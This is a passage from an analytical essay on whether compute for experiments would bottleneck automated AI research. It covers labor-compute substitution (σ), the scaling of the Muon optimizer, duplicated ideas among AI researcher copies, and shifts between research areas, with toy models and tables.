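Muon is a better test of that. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, and it evens out each change so that a few directions don't dominate. Jordan introduced it in October 2024 in the nanoGPT speedrun, a hobbyists' contest, on a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. By July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The idea still worked at that scale, though training K2 took hundreds of thousands of times as much compute as one of the speedrun's runs.

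Moonshot's earlier paper, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), reports that Muon needed two adjustments before it worked well in larger models. Then, according to the company's technical report on Kimi K2, a test model with 53 billion parameters developed exploding values in its attention layers, the parts that determine which earlier words matter. Moonshot added a fix and trained K2 without any jumps in the loss.

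This example supports both sides. The good idea came from small runs, but Moonshot still needed larger ones to make it safe. However, the last problem appeared in a test model with about a twentieth of K2's total parameters. If validation at a tenth of full scale is usually enough, it needs a tenth as much compute, and the ceiling in the first example rises from 10 to 100.

Muon's advantage may also shrink as models grow. Moonshot estimated that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW, the standard optimizer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) tuned the rival methods more carefully and found that Muon-type optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. A lab that adopted such an optimizer because of its small-scale results would have made a reasonable choice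 but overestimated the speedup for larger models.

Successes like Muon are also the ones we hear about. For every idea that made it from the speedrun to a frontier model, there may be dozens that a laboratory tried at larger scale and dropped without announcing it. Without knowing how many, we can't say how reliable small-scale screening is.

### A decade of scarcer near-frontier experiments

In a note for Forethought, Davidson raises a historical objection to the whole argument. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer experiments near the frontier than it could ten years ago. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed. Davidson concludes that they weren't a real bottleneck and adds that laboratories may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller fractions of their compute.

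The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because an input can become much scarcer without anyone noticing if it took up only a small share of resources. Suppose validation took 1 percent of research compute a decade ago, and each validation run now takes ten times as large a share of the compute available. A unit of progress that used to take 100 units of compute now takes 109, so the pace drops by 8 percent, which is too little to detect in the history of AI. But if screening took no compute, the maximum pace would have dropped from 100 times the original pace to 10 times.

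Besides validation, laboratories in the past were short of people to think of ideas and write code, and of compute for small experiments. Those other inputs grew quickly, which could easily have hidden the effect of scarcer large runs. Automation would make labor abundant while research compute stays fixed, and no laboratory has been in that position.

The objection also relies on a worldwide figure, but a frontier laboratory validates its ideas on its own chips. Without figures like Denain and Wu's for earlier years, we don't know whether the number of near-frontier experiments *per laboratory* has fallen.

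Measured progress can also be steady without a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' algorithmic efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the apparent progress comes from using an old idea on bigger computers. Discovery could therefore have slowed during the decade without the slowdown showing up in the usual measurements.

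Evidence from the past decade doesn't rule out that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck, but it doesn't prove that they are. Davidson's second point, that experiments can be smaller than people think, is stronger than his first. Muon and the transfer of settings both support it.

### A constant need or a growing one

A heavy need for validation doesn't by itself make σ fall. Suppose validation has always taken 80 percent of a laboratory's research compute. In the compute-floor model, σ is then 0.6, and it would fall only to 0.5 even if screening needed no compute. Unlimited labor could speed up this laboratory's research by only a quarter, but a forecaster who measured its σ today would forecast its progress about right.

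If validation takes 10 percent, nearly all of the fall in σ is still to come, even though its current value of 0.95 looks harmless. So the argument for a *falling* σ is strongest if validation takes a small share today. People who say that full-scale runs already dominate AI research are arguing that σ is low, not that it will fall.

Validation's share can grow because cheap labor shrinks the other part, as in the table, which moves the laboratory along its equal-output curve. It can also grow because each unit of progress comes to need more validation, which changes the curve itself. Cunningham and colleagues list as an open question whether bigger training runs increase the need for experimental compute. If bigger runs do, the effect should largely stop in a software intelligence explosion, because the biggest run can't keep growing when the hardware is fixed.

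Validation could still become harder for another reason. Researchers will first adopt the ideas they can test in small experiments, so a growing share of the remaining ideas will have effects that appear only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possible reply that laboratories may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for ideas that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. That would reduce the need for large runs, though nobody knows whether those ideas would be as good.

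As noted earlier, the compute floor must shrink about 32-fold for σ to stay at 0.95 while labor grows a thousandfold. Bundling five changes per run and avoiding the three failures in every four attempts would together shrink it 20-fold. On those assumptions, σ would end at 0.92, compared with 0.54 if validation didn't improve. Also running validation at a tenth of full scale would shrink the floor by more than the required 32-fold.

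But a laboratory can eliminate its failed runs only once, and bigger bundles make it harder to tell which change had which effect. With a million times the labor, the same 20-fold improvement leaves σ at 0.52. Keeping σ at 0.95 would take a 1,000-fold reduction in validation compute per unit of progress, and most of that reduction would probably have to come from smaller runs.

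## Checking whether similar AI researchers run short of different ideas

A laboratory can make better use of its chips by testing better ideas as well as by making each test smaller. More research labor can produce more distinct ideas, which lets the laboratory choose better ones to test with its limited compute. But copies of one AI model tend to propose similar ideas, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. If the thousandth copy only repeats what the first hundred proposed, it saves no compute, and labor becomes a weaker substitute for compute (σ falls).

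Today's models repeat themselves, but σ will fall only if the repetition gets worse as labor grows and laboratories run out of cheap ways to make their AI researchers differ. The evidence for these two conditions is weaker than the evidence that models repeat themselves.

### A pool of ideas that runs dry

The model below is another illustration that doesn't come from any published paper. Suppose researchers can reach a pool of M ideas, and each of their n proposals is a random draw from it. The chance that a particular idea never comes up is about e^(−n/M), so the expected number of distinct ideas is

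D = M(1 − e^(−n/M))

Now let n measure labor, L, and let the pace of progress be Y = √(K·D), a Cobb–Douglas function that gives compute, K, and distinct ideas, D, equal weight. If every proposal were new, σ would be 1.

One percent more proposals brings g percent more distinct ideas, where g = u/(e^u − 1) and u = n/M. The value of g is close to 1 when there are few proposals and falls toward zero as repeats become more common. One unit of compute is worth L/(K·g) units of labor.

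To find σ, add one percent more labor and remove enough compute to keep the pace the same. Distinct ideas rise by g percent, so compute falls by g percent, and the ratio of labor to compute rises by 1 + g percent. Meanwhile g itself falls by u + g − 1 percent, which raises the exchange rate further, by u + 2g percent in total. Therefore

σ = (1 + g)/(u + 2g)

The table applies this to a pool of 1,000 ideas.

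| Proposals | Distinct ideas | σ | Pace with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.73 | 2.58 |
| 3,000 | 950 | 0.35 | 3.16 |
| 10,000 | nearly 1,000 | 0.10 | 3.24 |

If every proposal were new, going from 100 to 10,000 proposals would make progress ten times as fast. Here it makes progress a little over three times as fast, and almost all of that gain comes from the first 3,000.

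Only *saturating duplication*, which gets worse until additional researchers add almost no new ideas, lowers σ. Growth models usually assume constant duplication, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does with its fixed λ. For example, if each tenfold rise in labor always brings 3.2 times as many distinct ideas, D grows with the square root of labor. Most of the extra labor is wasted, but the pace is still a Cobb–Douglas function of compute and labor, with less weight on labor, and σ stays at 1. If the same square root is used in a CES function with equal weights and a σ of 0.71, σ measured in raw labor is 0.79 at today's mix and rises slightly as labor grows.

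The even pool in the table is also too simple, because some ideas occur to a model far more often than others. Suppose 80 percent of proposals go to ten favorites and the rest are spread evenly over the other 990 ideas. A hundred proposals then contain only about 30 distinct ideas, but 1,000 contain 191 and 10,000 contain 869. There is much more repetition at the start than in the even pool, yet going from 1,000 to 10,000 proposals still multiplies the number of distinct ideas by 4.5, compared with 1.6 in the even pool. So we can't use how often models repeat themselves now to predict how soon they will run out of ideas. We would have to count the new ideas as the number of proposals goes up tenfold, and then tenfold again.

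The pool of ideas can also grow, because experiments lead to new ideas and better models can think of more. σ depends only on n/M, so it stays constant if the pool grows as fast as labor. If labor grows a thousandfold from the table's first row and the pool only a hundredfold, σ ends at 0.73. Researchers also do more than propose ideas, so σ for research as a whole would probably fall less than it does here.

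### How much language models repeat themselves

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had each of 25 language models answer 100 open-ended requests, 50 times per request. They scored how similar pairs of answers were, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests get 0.1 to 0.2 and identical answers get 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

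These numbers overstate the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. When they took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. But nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether those would have been more varied.

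The most useful result for the pool model comes from asking AI models for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original research, and 90 percent of the answers compared time to a river. But the answers also contained 144 different comparisons, or 78 without one model that answered with long lists. This fits the pool with a few favorites much better than the even one, because extra draws mostly repeat the river comparison but still produce some new ones.

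Other evidence suggests that AI adds new ideas more slowly than people do. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analyzed 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. This is the right kind of measurement, but GPT-4 is an old model, and admissions essays are very different from AI research.

### Repetition in research proposals

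The largest comparison of research ideas is in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026). They used five systems for generating research ideas, each with five language models, and collected 219,655 ideas across 12 fields of science. Each attempt started from five published papers. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same research area was 0.554, 7.5 percent lower than the 0.599 for human papers. All the prompts asked for novelty, and one asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

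A gap of 7.5 percent doesn't seem like a shortage of ideas, although an average distance doesn't measure how many distinct ideas there are, and most of the models were small. Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas included a question that wasn't in the starting papers, while 90.4 percent included a new method. In much of AI research the question stays the same for years (how to train a better model with less compute), so new methods may be enough.

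Tang and Yang also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao and colleagues, which reports that AI tools expand scientists' impact but narrow science's focus. That paper is about human scientists who use AI tools, so it shows at most that AI can draw people toward the same topics.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found far more repetition in four areas of AI research. They had six language models write proposals in groups of 300 and compared them with human papers published in 2026. Their diversity score is the share of a proposal's content that doesn't overlap with any similar proposal in its group, with rarer kinds of overlap counting more. Human papers scored 84 to 88 percent, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, scored 13 to 19 percent when it could choose its own topics.

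Then they gave each agent a topic. K2 Horizon, a larger model, now scored between 77 and 83 percent, up from between 38 and 66 percent when the agents chose their own topics. That is close to the human level, but the comparison somewhat favors the AI because the human groups were larger, with 1,136 to 5,188 papers, and it's easier to find a close match for any given paper in a larger group.

### Making AI researchers differ

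Much of the repetition seems to come from asking every copy the same question. Listing different topics for the copies takes almost no effort, so this is a strong reply to the argument. Zhong and colleagues counted the tasks that automated research agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on. Agents that chose freely covered 36 tasks, while the same number of human papers covered 200. Agents that were assigned topics and could see each other's earlier proposals covered 192, and they combined tasks with methods in 3,441 different ways, more than the 2,871 in the human papers.

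A list of topics eventually runs out too. The human papers used 200 tasks and 268 methods, which makes 53,600 possible pairs, many of them presumably pointless. With 300,000 agents, a thousand times as many as in one of the groups of 300, five or six agents would have to share each pair.

Rewording the prompt helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to avoid whatever most language models would say. The strongest rewordings cut the share of answers with the most common idea from 48 to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise reports that prompts can make individual ideas more novel while the models' ideas remain similar to one another.

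A laboratory can also mix models from different companies. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from two different language models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes only about a third of the gap to human papers. A frontier laboratory may not want to mix models, because it would have to use weaker ones or show its research to a competitor.

Letting agents talk to each other can make their ideas less varied. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that larger groups and denser communication led agents to settle on an idea too early. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked to improve a model after its initial training, and within an hour all four were using the same public dataset. The alternatives they tried later scored lower, so agreeing wasn't necessarily a mistake. The agents also built on each other's work, and every new best result after hour 21 combined training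 by several of them.

A coordinator seems to give agents the benefits of sharing results with less herding. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared agents that explored independently, agents that only shared results, and agents that shared results and had specialized roles. In all seven comparisons on writing faster code for chips, the agents with roles produced code that ran in 1.3 to 33.9 percent less time than code from the agents that only shared results.

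Human researchers also often work on the same problems, but they usually take different approaches. Among the human papers on machine learning systems that Zhong and colleagues collected, 28 percent shared a problem with at least one of the papers most similar to them, 43 percent shared a motivation, and only 4 percent shared an approach. A laboratory would want roughly this pattern from a thousand AI researchers.

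### What happens as the number of agents grows

Most of this evidence compares AI with people at one group size, which can't distinguish constant duplication from saturating duplication. For two models, Zhong and colleagues enlarged the group from 300 proposals to as many as 5,188 and measured how many elements of the human papers the proposals matched. The number of matches levelled off far below the human level. This could mean that the agents ran out of different ideas, but they may instead have kept producing new ones that no human happened to publish. Both models were also relatively cheap.

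*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four working in parallel. The parallel agents did better on three of four tasks, but no better on the fourth, which involved training a small language model. Their progress also slowed as sessions got longer. On one programming problem, where parallel agents had beaten a single agent by 21 percent, the second half of the budget improved their best score by only 1.2 percent. Periodically clearing the agents' memories helped, so part of the slowdown came from the buildup of old attempts, which a laboratory can fix at no cost.

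Adding agents does keep improving results when the work divides easily. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent passed 34 percent of the tests, 128 agents passed 51 percent, and 1,024 passed 55 percent. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. But the agents were copying an existing program, so the task depended more on the amount of labor than on the variety of ideas.

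Some apparent evidence for saturation comes from an assumption about the shape of the curve. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits the performance of research agents with a formula that approaches a score of 100 percent as the number of agents grows. Because that ceiling is built into the formula, the fitted curve would have flattened whatever the data looked like.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

The most careful argument for saturation is in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* by Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI. A second team that writes the same paper as the first adds nothing, unlike a second factory that makes the same robots. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this *parallelization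 technology*. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that parallelization technology can absorb.

Standard growth models have no such limit. With a constant λ of 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers always doubles the pace, even if a billion are already at work. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements one after another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which credits the point to Trammell, suggests the limit might arise because a growing population of AI researchers would first divide up the tasks that divide most easily, so each further task would be harder to share out.

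The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the limit rises. If parallelization technology improves as fast as research effort grows, nothing changes. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than AI technology, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continual acceleration.

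Trammell describes two bottlenecks, and only the second is about σ. The first is that some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips can run more experiments in parallel but can't shorten any of them, so this slows research even when labor and compute grow together, and it needn't change how well one replaces the other. The second is that AI researchers have to make plans that don't repeat each other and learn from each other's results. This can lower σ, because the lab could still use more chips after it has no use for more researchers.

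Trammell thinks today's copies of a model are much less varied than a human team of the same size. Even if every copy were as smart as Einstein, they would all have the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, given enough investment, because developers can retrain a neural network far more easily than anyone can change a human brain. Copies can also share code and records without years of training, which could raise the limit a great deal in one step.

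He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. That would show when additional agents start to repeat each other. To learn about σ, the experimenter would also have to vary the compute available for the agents' experiments. If a group of 1,000 agents makes no more progress with another 1,000 agents but does with more compute, labor has become a poor substitute for compute. If neither helps, something else is limiting progress.

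### Smarter researchers instead of more of them

A laboratory can use its gains to run better AI researchers as well as more copies, and many copies of a weak researcher may never equal a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research labor simply added up, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does.

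In the pool model, a smarter researcher can reach more ideas, which raises M and keeps σ from falling as far. But smarter models may also agree with each other more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of up to 349 models and found that pairs often gave the same wrong answer, especially when both were accurate overall. In Tang and Yang's data, GPT‑5.4, the only leading commercial model they tried, had the narrowest range of ideas, but it was also the only model whose ideas resembled papers that were as well cited as later human work. A laboratory would probably accept the narrower range, because a few good ideas save more compute than many poor ones.

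Intelligence can have diminishing returns too. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks for machines and tasks for people, with each kind acting as a bottleneck on the other. Suppose machines do half the tasks and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. When machines are no more cost-effective than people, improving them by one percent speeds up research by 0.5 percent. When they are 100 times as cost-effective, the same improvement speeds it up by only 0.09 percent. If machines do nine tenths of the tasks, the gain at the same cost-effectiveness is still 0.47 percent. Smarter AI researchers therefore help most if they can also take on more kinds of work.

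### Choosing which experiments to run

Having many different ideas saves no compute unless someone can tell which ones are worth testing. Suppose the true value of ideas follows a bell curve, and an AI judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values. The idea it scores highest out of 1,000 is on average 0.97 standard deviations better than a typical idea. With a correlation of 0.7, the highest-scoring idea out of only ten is on average 1.08 standard deviations better, so improving judgment can help more than generating a hundred times as many ideas.

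Reviewers still rate AI proposals as less likely to work than human ones. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers score 192 proposals and papers without knowing who wrote them. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reviewers gave the AI proposals 50 for expected success and the human papers 71. AI proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest, at 47. So if a lab spreads its agents out to get more varied ideas, some of the ideas it gains may be ones that people had good reason not to pursue.

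In an experiment described in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), experts rated an AI agent's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the agent often repeated itself and was bad at evaluating its own work. When researchers later carried out AI and human ideas in full, the ideas rated highly for novelty didn't live up to their ratings.

A more direct test is whether a model can predict an experiment's result, since a laboratory needn't run an experiment whose result it already knows. *TasteVal* (2026) gives models a description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones, then asks for the score. A useful predictor has to beat simple rules, such as guessing that the next score will equal the best one so far. Learning to predict well also takes compute. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests whether records of past experiments can prevent unnecessary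 runs, and notes that producing those records takes a lot of compute. A large laboratory already has such records from its ordinary work, so it has already used most of that compute.

AI judgment is already good enough to save some compute on small tasks, as it did for the better models in Prime Intellect's speedrun contest. It's less clear that a lab can improve its judgment by adding copies. Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.6. Averaging the scores of ten copies removes 36 percent of the variance in their errors, and averaging a million removes only 40 percent. The remaining 60 percent comes from errors the copies share, which the lab can discover only by running the experiment.

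If AI judgment is poor today, labor isn't yet replacing much compute in this way, and σ could rise as judgment improves. σ would fall later, if labs kept adding copies after the copies' judgment had stopped improving.

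## Checking whether automation leaves the most compute-hungry work for last

The reasons considered so far for a falling σ treat AI research as one activity, but labor replaces compute better in some kinds of research than in others. A programmer can often speed up a piece of code by reading it and thinking, and can check the result in minutes. Someone with an idea for a new model architecture has to train models to find out whether it helps. If automated researchers quickly find most of the improvements that need little compute, most of the remaining work will require training models. σ for the laboratory as a whole would then fall even if σ in each research area stayed the same.

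### Where AI makes progress first

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making finished models run faster or getting better answers out of them. They expect it to help less with architectures, where checking takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and Shetty similarly expect agents to do well at improving prompts and scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), but less well at pretraining, the long first stage of training, because testing whether a change works at scale is compute-intensive. These predictions come mostly from first principles, and Cunningham and Shetty call their diagrams of the pattern "very heuristic".

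The collected examples fit the idea that automation leaves the most compute-hungry work for last. An AI system called TTT-Discover made one piece of chip code, used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, over 15 percent better than the best human versions. In AlgoTune, a set of programming tasks, one of the largest gains was a 142-fold speed-up from replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard library. In the nanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, two code changes from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, while the Muon optimizer, which came from human research, cut it by 21 percent.

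Those examples date from April 2026 or earlier. Better models have since done more than tidy up code, as Fable 5 did in Prime Intellect's step-counting contest. But every run in that contest is small, so the result suggests that the compute needed to check an idea matters more than the subject of the research.

A bigger problem with the argument is that work can be easy to check and still have a low σ. Agents may do well in an area because they can run hundreds of small experiments there, as Karpathy's agent did. Labor and compute then grow together, and more labor might achieve little without more runs. The argument works only if labor substitutes well for compute in the areas where AI is ahead. That seems likely for code, which a programmer can analyze without training a model. It's less obvious for prompts and scaffolds, and nobody has measured σ area by area.

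### Averaging over research areas

Suppose the argument is right about this, and a laboratory has one labor-friendly area with a σ of 1.5 and one compute-hungry area with a σ of 0.4. If 70 percent of its spending goes to the labor-friendly area, the weighted average is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 1.17. If that share drops to 30 percent, the average is 0.73. Labor and compute have gone from substitutes to complements overall, although σ hasn't changed in either area. The average falls below 1 when the labor-friendly share drops below about 55 percent.

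This calculation ignores substitution *between* areas. A laboratory that is short of compute can move money to the area that needs less of it, which is another way of replacing compute with labor. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* includes this effect in a formula for factories:

σ_total = (1 − χ)·σ_within + χ·ε

Applied to research, σ_within is the average elasticity inside the areas, and ε measures how easily progress in one area replaces progress in another. The term χ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the areas differ more in how they split their spending between labor and compute. (The average inside the areas also gives more weight to an area that spends about equally on both.)

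Suppose compute takes 30 percent of spending in the labor-friendly area and 80 percent in the compute-hungry one. Then χ is a little over 0.2, and the formula gives these values of σ for the whole laboratory:

| Share of spending in the labor-friendly area | Simple average | σ if ε = 0 | σ if ε = 1 | σ if ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.17 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |

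The simple average is therefore too low if the areas easily replace each other and too high if they have to advance together. The shift in spending lowers σ in every column, but with 30 percent of spending in the labor-friendly area, σ stays above 1 if ε is more than about 1.7.

The direction of the shift also depends on ε. Automation makes labor cheaper, which cuts costs most in the labor-friendly area. If ε is above 1, the laboratory responds by spending a larger share of its money there. The argument depends on that share shrinking, which happens only if ε is below 1 or the area starts to run out of improvements.

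Manufacturing gives some idea of how much this matters. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* estimates a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 within American plants and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. It attributes about a third of all substitution to shifts between plants. The σ for the whole sector fell only slightly between 1972 and 2007. Factories automated over that period, but much more slowly than AI labs are automating now.

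### Low ceilings and costs that add

Cunningham and colleagues describe two reasons why the areas that AI improves might come to matter less.

Some areas of AI research have little room for improvement. The half-efficient chip code mentioned earlier, for example, can only double in speed. Other areas have had far more room. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If agents are best at the work with the least room for improvement, they will finish it soon.

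Some evidence suggests that agents use up the improvements they are good at finding. METR (2026) measures the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents do better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. METR expects this budget to be smaller on problems that other agents have already worked on. It also expects that people assisted by AI would sometimes do much better than agents alone, so they may still find improvements in an area that agents have exhausted.

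The other reason is that the compute used by different processes can add up. In reinforcement learning, for example, generating attempts at a problem and learning from them both take compute. If A₁ is the efficiency of the learning step and A₂ that of generating attempts, overall efficiency A follows the formula given earlier, 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. Start with both equal to 1, so that A is 0.5. If AI makes generation ten times as efficient, 1/A falls from 2 to 1.1 and A rises to 0.91, which is 1.8 times its starting value. Even if generation took no compute at all, A would only double. If generation also has a low limit and can only double in efficiency, A rises by a third.

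Cunningham and colleagues think this could produce "growth spurts", in which AI progress feeds on itself for a while and then stops accelerating. An example with invented numbers shows how short a spurt could be. Suppose a one percent gain in A₂ directly speeds up further improvements to A₂ by 0.5 percent, and a one percent gain in overall efficiency speeds them up by another 3 percent because it makes the AI researchers more capable. Let e be the percentage by which A rises when A₂ rises by one percent. In their model, progress accelerates as long as

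0.5 + 3e − (1 − e) > 1

which means that e has to be above 0.375. It starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.375 when A₂ is about 1.7 times A₁. By then the whole process is only 25 percent more efficient than at the start.

Additive costs don't lower σ by themselves. σ falls only if the neglected step is also the more compute-intensive one to improve and the laboratory moves its researchers and chips to that step. The laboratory would have good reason to do so, because after the tenfold gain in generation, a one percent improvement in the learning step saves ten times as much compute as a one percent improvement in generation.

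### The reply that one good route is enough

In his note for Forethought, Davidson replies to this kind of argument in the last of his reasons for doubting compute bottlenecks, which he lists in roughly increasing order of importance. A CES function with a negative ρ is a "weakest link" model, in which a shortage of one input holds everything back. Davidson suggests a "strongest link" model instead, in which AI can improve by several routes and only one of them has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better scaffolds, or use better models to produce better training data. Each route has its own ρ, and researchers will choose the route that makes the best use of abundant labor. Compute then limits progress only if it limits every route.

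Small experiments and better designs can save compute within an area, but their limits are discussed above. Scaffolds and data are separate areas, so the reply depends mostly on them.

Chambers and Toda (2023) work out a formal version of the reply for land in *Linearity, Geometry, and Substitution in Aggregate Production*. They consider an economy with farms, which need land, and an industry that needs only labor. If the two outputs simply add, every extra worker goes into the industry once the ratio of labor to land passes a certain level. Land then no longer limits growth, and σ for the whole economy is infinite, even if it is low on the farms.

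The same mathematics applies to a laboratory with two research areas, though Chambers and Toda don't discuss AI. Suppose pretraining research has a σ of 0.5 and a speed ceiling of 2. A second area needs no research compute, but a researcher there adds only a tenth as much progress as one more researcher would add in pretraining today, so at first nobody works there. Once labor has grown a little over fivefold, the next researcher adds more in the second area than in pretraining. With a thousand times the labor, the laboratory's pace is 51 times today's. A forecaster who measured σ today would correctly find 0.5, but would wrongly predict that the laboratory could never exceed twice today's pace.

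Shifts between areas can raise σ as much as they can lower it. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* cites a 1955 result by the economist Houthakker that an economy can have a σ of 1 even if every producer uses labor and capital in fixed proportions.

The land model's weak point is its assumption that doubling the labor in the second area always doubles its output. That may be reasonable for factories that make more of the same goods, but research has to find something new each time. A low ceiling on what the second area can produce would end the process.

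### Alternatives or weak links

Whether one good route is enough depends partly on whether the areas are different ways of doing the same job. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) distinguish tasks from the procedures for doing them. A farmer can till the soil by hand, with an ox or with a tractor, and these procedures can replace one another. But the farmer has to both till the soil and plant the seed, and no improvement in tilling makes up for a failure to plant.

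In Jones and Tonetti's model of the American economy, tasks are weak links, so the slowest ones limit output. They calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did, nearly all productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened. This suggests that rapid progress on some tasks adds little to output without progress on the others. The calculation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each sector was automated, and Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers will change. Another limitation is that the scarce input in their model is human labor, whereas in automated AI research it would be compute.

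AI research seems to contain both kinds of case. If new code runs twice as fast and a new architecture needs a third of the operations, training takes a sixth of the compute. Because these gains multiply, their growth rates add, and a laboratory can keep up its pace by improving either one. Such areas are alternatives, as Davidson's reply requires, until one of them can't be improved further. When the compute used by each part adds up, as in the reinforcement learning example, a laboratory can also progress for a while by improving only one part, but the neglected part soon takes up most of the compute.

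The answer also depends on what the laboratory wants its models to do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Better scaffolds and faster code might be enough to keep improving the narrow ability. The broad abilities may also need new kinds of data or a better way of learning, and if they do, more of the areas have to advance together.

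### How much room the labor-friendly areas have

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. For all AI software, including what happens after pretraining, they cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year. Everything outside pretraining therefore contributed a factor of 1.2 or 3.3 a year, which is about an eighth or about half of total progress, measured in doublings. The higher figure overstates how much progress researchers can make with little compute, because it includes reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of compute.

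Data may be the most promising of these areas. Cunningham and colleagues describe filtering pretraining data as a one-time gain, but they think AI could keep producing data for later training and help design the problems that models practice on. Someone still has to train a model on the new data to find out whether it helps, so this route also requires compute.

A labor-friendly area would also need enormous room for improvement to sustain fast progress for long. If software now improves threefold a year, an area with room for a tenfold improvement could sustain today's pace by itself for about two years. At 50 times that pace, it would last 15 days, and an area with room for a 1,000-fold improvement would last about six weeks. Sustaining the faster pace for a year would take an improvement of about 24 orders of magnitude, more than the 6 to 16 that Forethought's model allows for all of AI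 software.

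## Setting the reasons for a fall against the reasons for a rise

The reasons for a fall mostly assume that research methods stay the same as labor becomes plentiful. But laboratories developed those methods while good researchers were scarce and expensive. Once research labor is cheap, laboratories have a reason to look for methods that use far more of it and far less compute. If they find such methods fast enough, σ will hold steady or even rise.

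### Methods that suit the new mix

Davidson's note for Forethought gives a secondhand range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economists' estimates of ρ and reports that estimates covering longer periods tend to be higher. Charles Jones offers an explanation in *Growth, capital shares, and a new perspective on production functions* (2003). (This is the Jones who later wrote *Past Automation and Future A.I.* with Tonetti, not the one who divided research into tasks for machines and people.) In his account, a firm that hires many more workers still has its old equipment and procedures in the short run, so the new workers add little. In the long run, people invent ways of working that suit the new mix, and production approaches the Cobb–Douglas form, where σ is 1.

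An invented example shows how this could work in a laboratory. Suppose every research method has a σ of 0.71, but the laboratory can choose among many. A method of type B gets B times as much out of each unit of compute as today's method, and only 1/B as much out of each unit of labor. The pace is then

Y = [0.5(BK)^ρ + 0.5(L/B)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The best choice is B = √(L/K), which makes the two terms equal and gives Y = √(KL). This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so a laboratory that keeps switching to the best method has a σ of 1, even though no single method does. With a thousand times the labor, the pace is 4.9 with today's method and 32 with the best one.

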